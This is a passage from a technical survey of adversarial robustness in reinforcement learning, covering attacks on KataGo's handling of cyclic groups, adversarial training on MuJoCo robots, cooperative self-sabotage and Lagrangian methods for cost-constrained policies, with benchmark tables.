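Retraining the existing adversary to attack the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, less than training the transformer took. That looks like a lot of compute by comparison mainly because the transformer had so little training.

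### What the defences achieved

Stopping a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's defensive training took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack that followed took 1,195. A developer who learns about a particular attack can therefore stop it quickly.

New attacks on the defended versions also became harder, but mainly when KataGo searched deeply. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the original adversary kept almost all of its strength, whereas the new adversary trained after the ninth round was nearly harmless and did not improve with further training. At 256 visits, the new adversary was winning over 60 percent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had managed against undefended KataGo. The defense therefore gave almost no protection when KataGo searched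 little.

A win rate below 50 percent, such as the ninth adversary's 42 percent, gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, because even an equilibrium policy can lose that often. The result is still a clear failure, because the program loses through a blunder that any amateur could avoid. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for such failures, "human robustness," and every version they tested fails it. A program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at a well-chosen moment, would consistently win games that the program loses.

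KataGo needed more search visits to beat the strongest adversaries, which use 600 visits, than to beat a copy of itself using 512. Search corrects errors about loops less efficiently than errors that arise between strong players.

### Why KataGo misjudges loops

David Wu, who created KataGo, attributes the weakness to a shortage of training examples. Many battles in Go are races in which each side tries to capture the other's group first. Self-play covers ordinary races well, but it rarely produces cyclic groups, whose stones form a loop, and what the network learns from ordinary races does not carry over to them. Cyclic groups also vary in the size of the loop, how firmly it is connected, whether the stones inside are safe or doomed, and how many liberties each group has. Wu expects the network to have many separate flaws across these cases. Training an adversary will uncover only one or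 two of them, because those are enough for it to win.

The results of the defences fit this account. When the developers added examples of one kind of loop, KataGo learned to handle it but remained vulnerable to others. The nine-round defence used many more adversarial games, but only one adversary at a time, and each adversary favoured a narrow range of shapes. Loops are a real example of the gap between average and worst-case error described earlier.

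A person who has seen one cyclic attack can defend against the others, because the same idea works each time, but KataGo's network needs many examples. A shortage of examples does not explain this difference. To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, which determines whether the loop is closed. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on cyclic positions changed activity in the same channels. These results suggest where the error arises, but they do not show what rule the network has learned or why that rule fails.

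The gift attack probably has a different cause. According to Wu, the arrangement of stones is fairly common in real games and usually harmless, because superko almost never affects the best move. He found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions, so the network seems to have learned to ignore the rule there. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, which explains why search corrects it more easily than a mistake about a large loop.

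Wu had also suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The vision transformer's losses show that changing the network's design is not enough to remove the weakness, though it may still reduce it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and trained it and a purely convolutional network on the same million human games. Both then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions in which the loop had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of these games and the mixed network lost 24 percent.

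That is a large improvement against one fixed adversary, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. They also measured how well each network predicted who would own the points on the board at the end of the game, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07. A network that always predicted 0 (undecided) would have an error of 1, so the mixed network was still confidently wrong in some positions.

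The convolutional network in this experiment had never played against itself during training but was still highly vulnerable, so self-play is not the only way to produce the weakness. If cyclic groups are also rare in expert human games, the result supports Wu's view that the shortage of examples matters more than the source of the games.

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play for another reason. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits has little incentive to explore unusual strategies, and both copies can learn the same wrong judgement. Training against a more varied population might help, and they suggest trying PSRO or the method behind DeepNash. Nobody has tested either on Go at this scale. The nine-round defence was a poor test of diversity because all the new opponents it added were descendants of one cyclic adversary.

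### Was KataGo trained for the worst case?

There was good reason to expect KataGo to play close to minimax. Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, so a complete search would find the best move in every position. Besides the convergence proofs for idealised self-play, Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that rock-paper-scissors cycles become less common among highly skilled players of real games.

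KataGo's training differs from the minimax problem because KataGo plays mostly against itself rather than its most harmful opponent. If both copies overvalue a loop, neither will try to capture it, and the games will contain no evidence of the mistake. Search won't reliably correct this, because it uses the same network to judge positions. Even ten million visits can cover only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible states.

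KataGo's losses are strong evidence that superhuman play in a zero-sum game doesn't imply near-minimax play. They are weaker evidence about methods designed to approach an equilibrium, because KataGo's developers were aiming for strength and efficiency. However, most of the neural methods tested in smaller games also remained far from equilibrium, which gives little reason for optimism.

The nine-round defence came closer to a worst-case objective, because it trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses. That opponent was still a poor substitute for a best response. From the fifth to the eighth round, the adversaries progressed so slowly that they trained only against KataGo limited to 64 visits or fewer, and some did badly when it searched more. In those rounds, KataGo was learning to resist attacks that would seldom have worked at its normal strength. Tseng and colleagues stopped after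 nine rounds because they ran out of computing budget, so the experiment doesn't show what a hundred rounds or stronger adversaries would achieve.

### Newer networks and the match with Shin Jin-seo

All of these results concern networks from May 2024 or earlier. That month, KataGo began releasing a larger convolutional design, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. By August 2026 it had also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a note from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but does not mention adversarial attacks. There appears to be no published adversarial test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The earlier vision transformer was vulnerable, but it had far less training and no adversarial examples, so it is a poor guide to the new ones. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of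 Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap in each game. The Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) puts his estimated chance of winning at 99 percent at the start of the final game. Shin had five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also could not compute during Shin's turns, according to a newspaper report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

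The match was still a notable achievement, because KataGo had previously won overwhelmingly against professionals with the same handicap. But it does not measure exploitability, because even a perfect player can lose after giving away enough stones. Shin won by avoiding complicated fights and protecting his early lead, which shows how few points he lost to ordinary mistakes. Pelrine's win after giving KataGo nine stones is much better evidence about its worst case, although he played against a network at least three years older.

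## Does training against an adversary protect against a stronger one?

KataGo's nine rounds of defensive training protected it from each adversary it had faced, but not from the next one. Researchers have run similar contests in simulated robot control since 2017, with adversaries that push the robot, alter its actions or falsify its sensor readings. Training against such an adversary usually raises a policy's return under attack. But better attacks have repeatedly cut the returns of previously defended policies, in one case from 2,511 to −1,296.

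Most of these experiments use the physics simulator MuJoCo. In HalfCheetah, one of its standard tasks, a two-dimensional robot with two legs earns reward for running forward. The policy observes 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and controls six joints. Returns from different papers are comparable only if the training algorithm and the limits on the attacker are the same.

### One optimisation inside another

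With π for the agent's policy, ν for the adversary's and J for the agent's expected return, the problem is

max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ],

where a limit ε caps the size of each disturbance. An exact method would find the worst ν for every π it considered. In practice, researchers alternate. They freeze the adversary and improve the agent for a while, then freeze the agent and improve the adversary.

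The adversary's training can stop at a poor attack, as can happen with learned best responses in games, and the agent's worst case then looks better than it is. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) calls estimates from such adversaries "overly optimistic". A weak adversary also makes the agent's training less effective, because the agent corrects only the weaknesses the adversary has found.

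An experiment on the video game Pong in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) shows how large the error can be. Two adversaries trained for the same number of steps against the same Pong player, and each could change a pixel by at most 0.0002 of the full brightness range. Without an adversary, the player scored 21, the maximum. One adversary lowered the score to 20 and the other to −21, the minimum. In theory, an exact solution to either adversary's training problem is a worst possible attack, but the weaker adversary had to choose a change for every pixel and did not learn a good attack in the time available.

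An adversary's success also depends on the reward used to train it. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) use language models to write and revise this reward for each victim. They report higher success rates than earlier methods for training adversaries.

### Pushing the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a force against the direction of motion. In the paper's method, RARL, an adversary pushes HalfCheetah's torso and feet and receives the negative of the agent's reward.

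*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, then trained a new adversary against each frozen policy. The RARL policies kept more of their return than ordinary ones, and performed better when the robot's mass or the friction changed. However, the new adversaries had the same powers as those used in training, so the test is little evidence of how the policies would handle other kinds of attack.

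The designer must also choose how hard the adversary can push. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from succeeding. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which has the same effect. To prevent this, it scores the ratio of the agent's accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbances, so that an adversary gains nothing from large pushes that do little extra harm.

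Even with a sensible limit, alternating training may not reach the minimax solution. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) says the objective in deep reinforcement learning is usually far from convex in the adversary's parameters and far from concave in the agent's, which can make the equilibrium prohibitively hard to find. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites a finding that RARL can be unstable even on linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory.

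### Falsifying the observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) studied an adversary that changes what the policy observes but not the true state, just as a faulty GPS reading gives the wrong position for a car without moving it. Its defence, SA-PPO, adds a penalty to PPO for how much the policy's action can change when the observation shifts within the allowed range.

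Making the policy less sensitive in this way is not always enough. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without a neural network. An agent on a small grid follows an exact optimal policy to its goal, but an adversary can repeatedly send it into a trap by reporting a neighbouring square instead of the true one. A policy that remembers earlier observations can almost eliminate the effect, because it can notice that the reports are inconsistent.

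Zhang and colleagues then trained a network to choose the false observations. On HalfCheetah, the network could shift each number in the observation by up to 0.15. Random noise of this size lowered the return of an undefended PPO policy from 7,117 to 5,486. Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack from 2020, lowered the return to 489, and the robot barely moved. The learned adversary lowered it to −660 by making the robot run backward.

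Their defence, ATLA, trains such an adversary alongside the agent. The best version also gives the agent a memory and adds SA-PPO's penalty. On HalfCheetah, it kept an average return of 4,806 under the worst of six types of attack, compared with 3,028 for SA-PPO. The test was thorough by the field's standards. The researchers ran hundreds of adversaries against a single policy, trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness.

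The adversary contributed less on Ant, a four-legged robot whose observation has 111 numbers. ATLA with memory but without the penalty kept only 716, while SA-PPO kept 2,511. Combining the two raised the figure to 3,765. The adversary likely contributed less because a strong one is harder to train when it has to choose 111 changes at every step.

### A stronger attack on the same defences

PA-AD, the attack that succeeded in Pong, avoids this difficulty by splitting the attack into two steps. A trained "director" chooses which way to push the victim's action, and a separate calculation finds the false observation that pushes it furthest that way. On HalfCheetah, the director chooses a direction for six joints instead of changes to 17 observed values. The calculation requires full access to the victim's network, which a developer testing a policy has but an outside attacker may not.

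The earlier defences did much worse on Ant against PA-AD, a stronger attack. SA-PPO's return was 3,412 under Robust Sarsa and 2,511 under the learned adversary, but −1,296 under PA-AD. ATLA's return fell from 3,765 to 220. The policies and the limit on the disturbance had not changed, so the earlier figures were higher than the worst-case return.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also trained policies against PA-AD, with a method called PA-ATLA. Under PA-AD, the PA-ATLA policies kept a return of 2,986 on Ant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they kept 2,521, about twice ATLA's 1,232. But PA-ATLA protected less well on Hopper against the older, weaker learned adversary, which lowered its return to 1,529. Its worst-case advantage over ATLA was therefore much smaller than its advantage under PA-AD.

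The paper ranks defences by their average return across five attacks, which is a poor measure of worst-case protection. SA-PPO's average on Ant is 2,855, even though one of the five attacks makes the robot run backward.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* introduced WocaR, which trains no adversary. At each update, it does the following.

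1. It computes bounds on the actions that the policy could take if the observation shifted by up to ε.
2. It trains a network to estimate the return if the agent took the worst of those actions at every later step.
3. It adjusts the policy to raise both this estimate and the ordinary return, with a penalty for sensitivity that is largest in states where a bad action costs most.

The paper proves that the exact version of this calculation gives the policy's worst-case return. The bounds in the first step may include actions that no allowed observation would cause. The result would then be too low, but still a valid lower bound. The trained version doesn't have this guarantee, because a network only approximates the values and, on continuous tasks, the gradient search for the worst action may miss it.

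The table shows average returns on HalfCheetah as the PA-AD and WocaR papers report them.

| Policy | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| WocaR | 6,032 | 5,319 | 5,365 | 4,269 |

Before PA-AD, ATLA's worst score was almost 1,800 points higher than SA-PPO's, but under PA-AD the two are nearly equal. WocaR has the highest worst score, and it needed half as many training steps as the ATLA methods.

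The table also contains evidence that the attacks were not optimal. The learned adversary did less damage to ATLA and WocaR than Robust Sarsa did, although in theory no attack within the same limit should do more damage than the learned adversary. PA-AD did less damage to the undefended policy than the learned adversary did. WocaR's 4,269 is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case return, and a later attack could lower it, as PA-AD did for ATLA. WocaR's developers also ran the tests themselves, and an outside group might have searched harder for a weakness.

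Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* that robust training usually assumes noise that is independent from one moment to the next, whereas real disturbances tend to persist, as a steady wind does. An exact worst-case policy already covers a persistent disturbance that obeys the same size limit at each step, but a policy's training may never have included one. Their method, GRAD, looks for an approximate equilibrium between the agent and an adversary whose disturbances are linked over time. They report that it was more robust than earlier methods to both linked and independent disturbances.

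### Altering the actions

A robot's motors may not do exactly what the policy commands. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets an adversary add a disturbance of up to ε to each part of the action. Its method learns a second value function by assuming the worst allowed disturbance at every later step. Like WocaR, it trains no attacker.

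The exact version provably converges to the minimax policy, the one with the best worst-case return. The practical version, OA-TD3, based on the standard algorithm TD3, departs from the theorem in several ways. It estimates values with neural networks and searches for the worst disturbance by gradient. It also trains the policy to maximise a weighted mix of ordinary and worst-case value, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary part, so even an exact solution to that mixed problem would not generally be the minimax policy.

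The researchers tested each policy with random disturbances and with attacks that use learned values. The table gives average returns with no attack and under the strongest attack. "TD3 with noise" was trained with random disturbances, and NR/PR-MDP is an older method that trains a policy alongside an adversary.

| Policy | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, strongest attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack |
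|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,745 | 2,941 | 5,548 | 719 |
| TD3 with noise | 11,167 | 2,902 | 5,330 | 2,130 |
| NR/PR-MDP | 1,461 | 676 | 705 | 56 |
| OA-TD3 | 12,088 | 3,228 | 6,228 | 2,853 |

On Ant, OA-TD3 clearly outperforms plain TD3 under attack. On HalfCheetah, it leads by only 287 points, and the margin of error on each figure is more than 400. The attack also cuts its ordinary return by 73 percent, slightly more than TD3's 70 percent. Random disturbances lowered its return only to 11,036, so a developer who tested with random noise alone would have missed most of the problem. The main comparison did not include an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, the kind that revealed weaknesses in earlier defences against false observations, so the true worst case may be even lower.

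### Disturbances that the training left out

Each of these defences assumes a particular kind of disturbance, and an attacker may use another. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an adversary that removes some of a player's legal actions, as a broken motor or a withdrawn software function might. The adversary must leave at least one action. The player trains for 500 games under the current restrictions, then the adversary is updated once, and the cycle repeats.

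In a version of Leduc poker with 40 cards, a player trained by deep Q-learning lost 0.09 chips per hand when all its actions were available. Removing actions at random increased the loss to 0.63, and the learned adversary increased it to 3.00. A player who folds every hand loses only the one-chip ante, so the adversary was probably preventing the player from folding when it mattered most. In smaller Leduc games, the learned adversary did more than twice as much damage as random removal, even when both affected the same number of situations. It also did more damage than random removal when it could not see the player's private card.

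Continued training under the restrictions did not restore the player's results. The player may still have learned well, because removing actions changes the game, and even perfect play in the new game may lose heavily. The minimax guarantee for the original game doesn't apply to the restricted one. Kujur notes that equilibrium methods such as CFR would have to solve the restricted game from scratch.

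An attack can also come from an agent with no part in the task. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks by bystanders that never interact directly with the victims but affect them through the shared environment. In training, the bystanders were rewarded for damaging the victims and delaying their task. They reduced the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 percent on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80 and 40 percent in two driving scenarios. In a few further experiments, existing defences did not stop the attack.

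Enlarging the uncertainty set to cover more disturbances is also risky. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) observes that earlier methods assume a well-chosen set. If the set includes conditions far harder than any the agent will meet, the adversary will choose those, and training on them will leave the agent less prepared for realistic ones.

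### Partners that sabotage a shared task

In cooperative tasks, the agents share a reward, so an adversarial partner can lower it simply by not helping or by wrecking the task. The agent training against that partner learns nothing from this, because no policy of its own would have done better. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem self-sabotage.

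The researchers illustrate this with a small game in which the agent chooses A or B. The partner has an action, E, that gives a reward of −1 whatever the agent does, so an ordinary adversary always plays E. Their rule requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the agent could have played, which excludes E. If the agent always plays A, the adversary can still play D, which works badly with A but is the best response to B. The agent therefore learns to play A and B equally often, which earns an average of at least 0.5 with any partner that obeys the rule.

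To enforce the rule in training, the researchers pair each adversary with an extra network called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to maximize its reward when playing with its manipulator, so training does not reward sabotage. The manipulator predicts how its own play will change the adversary's next update and steers the adversary toward policies that do badly with the agent under test. The adversary also plays some training games with that agent so that it does not fail merely because the agent is unfamiliar. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

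Lauffer and colleagues report that the method prevented sabotage and trained agents that were more robust to different partners in several cooperative games. However, the worst case it aims at is narrower than the usual one, because it includes only partners whose behaviour would make sense with some teammate, which excludes a malicious partner or a malfunctioning robot. In zero-sum games this restriction changes nothing, because harming the opponent is already a best response.

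### The price in ordinary performance

If ordinary training uses the undisturbed environment, an exact robust policy can't get a higher return there than an exact ordinary policy, and it will usually get a lower one. Trained robust policies sometimes do better, however. The best RARL policy on HalfCheetah scored 5,444 without disturbances, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinarily trained policy, and OA-TD3 beat plain TD3 on every task in its main comparison. In these cases, ordinary training had not found the optimal ordinary policy, and the disturbances or the extra value function may have helped the learner explore or avoid fragile solutions.

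Other defences greatly reduce ordinary return. SA-PPO's was about half that of undefended PPO on HalfCheetah, although it was slightly higher on Hopper. With the largest penalty Zhang and colleagues tried on Hopper, ordinary return fell to 1,436, less than half that of an undefended policy. NR/PR-MDP's ordinary return was only 15 percent of TD3's on HalfCheetah and 13 percent on Ant. Nie and colleagues describe such losses as common in methods that train against an active attacker.

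Whether a defence is worth the lower reward in runs without attacks depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction p of HalfCheetah runs face the most damaging attack in the table of false observations and the rest face none, undefended PPO averages 7,117(1 − p) − 660p, and WocaR averages 6,032(1 − p) + 4,269p. WocaR is better when p is above about 18 percent. For SA-PPO, the threshold is about 52 percent. A designer who fears a single disastrous run more than a low average would accept a defence at much lower attack rates. A stronger attack on WocaR would raise its threshold.

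## Do policies trained under cost limits keep to them?

A constrained MDP sets an easier target than adversarial training, which aims at a worst case. There is no adversary, and only the average cost per episode has to stay under a limit. Even so, trained policies often end up slightly above the limit, and some that meet it on average far exceed it in a minority of episodes.

### Putting a price on cost

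The most common training approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a price. With J_R for a policy's expected reward, J_C for its expected cost and κ for the limit, the agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ [J_C(π) − κ].

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward the agent loses for each unit of cost above the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a learned price because training adjusts it.

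1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(measured cost − κ), or with zero if that is negative. The learning rate η sets how fast the price moves.
4. Repeat with the new policy and the new price.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe learning algorithms, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and an η of 0.035. If the average cost per episode in the first batch is 50, step 3 raises λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. The code divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so cost's share of the weight in the policy update rises from almost none to 47 percent. A second batch with the same average would raise it to 64 percent.

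The Lagrangian method works with any standard learning algorithm, and a common baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds it to PPO. The results depend on the settings, however. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the OmniSafe library's documentation, warns that a high initial value or learning rate for the Lagrange multiplier can leave the agent with little reward, while low values can leave it over the cost limit.

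### Limiting each update

Lagrangian training lets the policy break the limit while the Lagrange multiplier is still too small. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) proposed CPO, a method that tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most κ and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

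The predictions use states that the current policy visits, but the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error can't push the new policy's cost above

κ + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in a state and the old policy choose all the later ones.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the allowed excess is 1,400 times ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows a cost 140 above the limit. When each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the allowed excess below 2.5 would require an ε of less than 0.0018. As with the bounds on greedy play, ε is a maximum over every state, which nobody can check in a large problem.

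The bound also assumes that CPO solves each update exactly. The practical version uses linear approximations of reward and cost, both estimated from samples. It then shrinks the step until the estimates satisfy the limit. If no step does, it updates the policy to lower cost, without regard to reward. To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also included in the cost a learned prediction of whether the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. In their experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline repeatedly over- and under-corrected before usually settling within the limit.

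### Why the best price does not ensure a safe policy

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and others that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap, meaning that the highest reward achievable within the limit equals the value of the Lagrangian problem at the best Lagrange multiplier. The proof does not guarantee that the trained network meets the limit.

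Suppose an agent chooses one of two routes per episode. The fast route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 50, the slow route has a reward and cost of 0, and the limit on average cost is 25. The best policy takes the fast route half the time, for an average reward of 0.5 and an average cost of 25. In the Lagrangian problem, the fast route scores 1 − 25λ and the slow route scores 25λ. Both scores equal 0.5 when λ is 0.02, which matches the best policy's average reward, so there is no duality gap. But at that λ, every mixture of the two routes also scores 0.5, including always taking the fast route, which has twice the allowed cost. If λ is any lower, the agent should always take the fast route, and if it is any higher, always the slow one, so adjusting λ switches the agent between exceeding the limit and using none of it.

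The average over training behaves better. Adding up step 3 over T rounds gives

average excess cost ≤ (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT),

which shrinks toward zero as long as λ stays bounded. As in self-play, this guarantee covers the average of all the policies and not the last one. Neural policies for robots also have trouble representing the mixture directly, because they usually choose actions from a single bell-shaped distribution, which can't be split between two separate routes. An evaluator who switches off the policy's randomness removes any mixing that it did learn.

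For each of several simulated tasks, Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed penalty weights on cost and picked the weight that best matched the limit. On a HalfCheetah task with a limit of 400, the policies trained at the chosen weight had an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation across ten random seeds was 428. Costs can't be negative, so a few seeds must have had very high costs while most had low ones. This fits the two-route example, although errors in picking the weight may also have contributed.

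The cost can also oscillate around the limit during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update sets the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) from the accumulated excess over the cost limit. The weight keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is too high by the time the cost comes down to the limit. The cost then drops well below the limit, and the weight falls until the agent breaks the limit again. Their PID version damps these swings by adding a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising.

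Oscillation remains a problem in more recent work. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most of the algorithms it compares struggle to reach a consistently safe policy because training oscillates near the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a more elaborate controller to address this oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to learn a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, and notes that the network makes the oscillation worse unless the method adds a penalty that responds immediately.

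Finally, the measured cost is only an estimate, so the penalty weight can rise or fall even when the policy has not changed. Suppose that 95 percent of a policy's episodes cost 0 and 5 percent cost 500, for a true average of 25. A batch of 30 episodes has a 21 percent chance of containing no expensive episodes, which makes the measured cost zero and lowers the penalty weight. It has a 45 percent chance of containing two or more, which puts the measured cost above 33 and raises the weight.

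### Measured costs since 2019

OpenAI released the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019. Its simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and each unsafe time step adds 1 to the episode's cost. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested the main algorithms on 18 tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode and three random seeds. On average, PPO-Lagrangian's excess over the limit was 3% of unconstrained PPO's, and CPO's was 59%.

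These results reversed the earlier ranking. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors on harder tasks, but they also left out the learned prediction that had given CPO its margin for error. The Lagrangian methods kept costs low but lost reward. PPO-Lagrangian kept only 24 percent of unconstrained PPO's return, compared with 78 percent for CPO. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost near the limit but earned almost no reward.

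Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the benchmark with more robots and tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, released SafePO alongside it, and ran 16 algorithms across 54 environments. *OmniSafe* (2023) provided a framework with common implementations of many methods. Spoor and colleagues used OmniSafe to train PPO with the standard multiplier update and with a PID update on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table gives average costs at the end of training for a limit of 25, with standard deviations across ten seeds.

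| Task | Standard update | PID update |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| Point Goal | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| Point Button | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 24.9 ± 8.4 |
| Point Push | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 20.4 ± 3.3 |
| Hopper Velocity | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Walker2d Velocity | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| Ant Velocity | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 18.6 ± 7.6 |

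The standard update's average exceeds the limit on four tasks and the PID update's on three, always by less than 6. Individual training runs vary much more. On Hopper, the standard update's average is just within the limit, but if results across seeds follow a bell curve, about 47 percent of runs would end above it. On Point Circle, about 26 percent would. A developer usually deploys one trained network, and the average over ten is weak evidence of whether that network is within the limit.

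The comparison also depends on the limit. With a limit of 10 on Point Goal, the PID policies had an average cost of 27.5, almost three times the limit, while those trained with the standard update averaged 9.1. The PID policies earned over three times as much reward. Spoor and colleagues used only one PID setting, without the term for rising costs, so this is not a full test of the method. They recommend testing at several limits. *SGPC* (2026), a November comparison of methods that reuse old training data, uses limits of 25, 15 and 5.

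Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the largest of the recent comparisons in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs its simulations on a graphics processor. They used ten seeds and trained each policy for 500 million steps, about 14 times as many as Spoor and colleagues. They tested eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a cost limit of 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Settings within the limit (of 24) | Highest average cost |
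|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 23 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update | 20 | 32.5 |
| PPO with PID | Adjusts a price with damping | 19 | 26.5 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 17 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 36.3 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | Subtracts cost from reward | 12 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 6 | 480.5 |
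| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 | 1,244.7 |

When methods that adjust to the limit exceed it, they usually do so by a small amount. The PID version exceeded it in five settings, but never by more than 1.5. Long training and tuned methods can therefore bring the average cost close to the limit, a better result than most of the neural methods achieved on exploitability.

The count of successes overstates how well the methods did. In three settings, unconstrained PPO also met the limit, so those settings hardly test safety. In the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk with most of its feet off the ground, five methods stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method overall but often gave up much of the reward. On the middle level of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

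The final costs also leave out violations during training, which matter if the robot learns in the real world. Of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked, P3O generally learned fastest but also violated the limit most. On a humanoid running task, its average excess over all of training was larger than the limit, although the final policy was safe. With camera images instead of direct sensor readings, the methods earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images.

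Tomilin and colleagues also measured how the number of random seeds affects the uncertainty of a final score. The 95 percent confidence interval extended about 40 percent on either side of the score with three seeds and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, the first three seeds gave similar scores by chance, so the interval was narrower than with 20. The Safety Gym results are also uncertain because they used three seeds each.

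### What an average leaves out

If 5 percent of a policy's episodes cost 500 and the rest cost 0, the policy exactly meets an average-cost limit of 25. Its average cost over the worst 5 percent of episodes (its CVaR) is 500, 20 times the limit. A table of average costs would not distinguish this policy from one that costs 25 in every episode.

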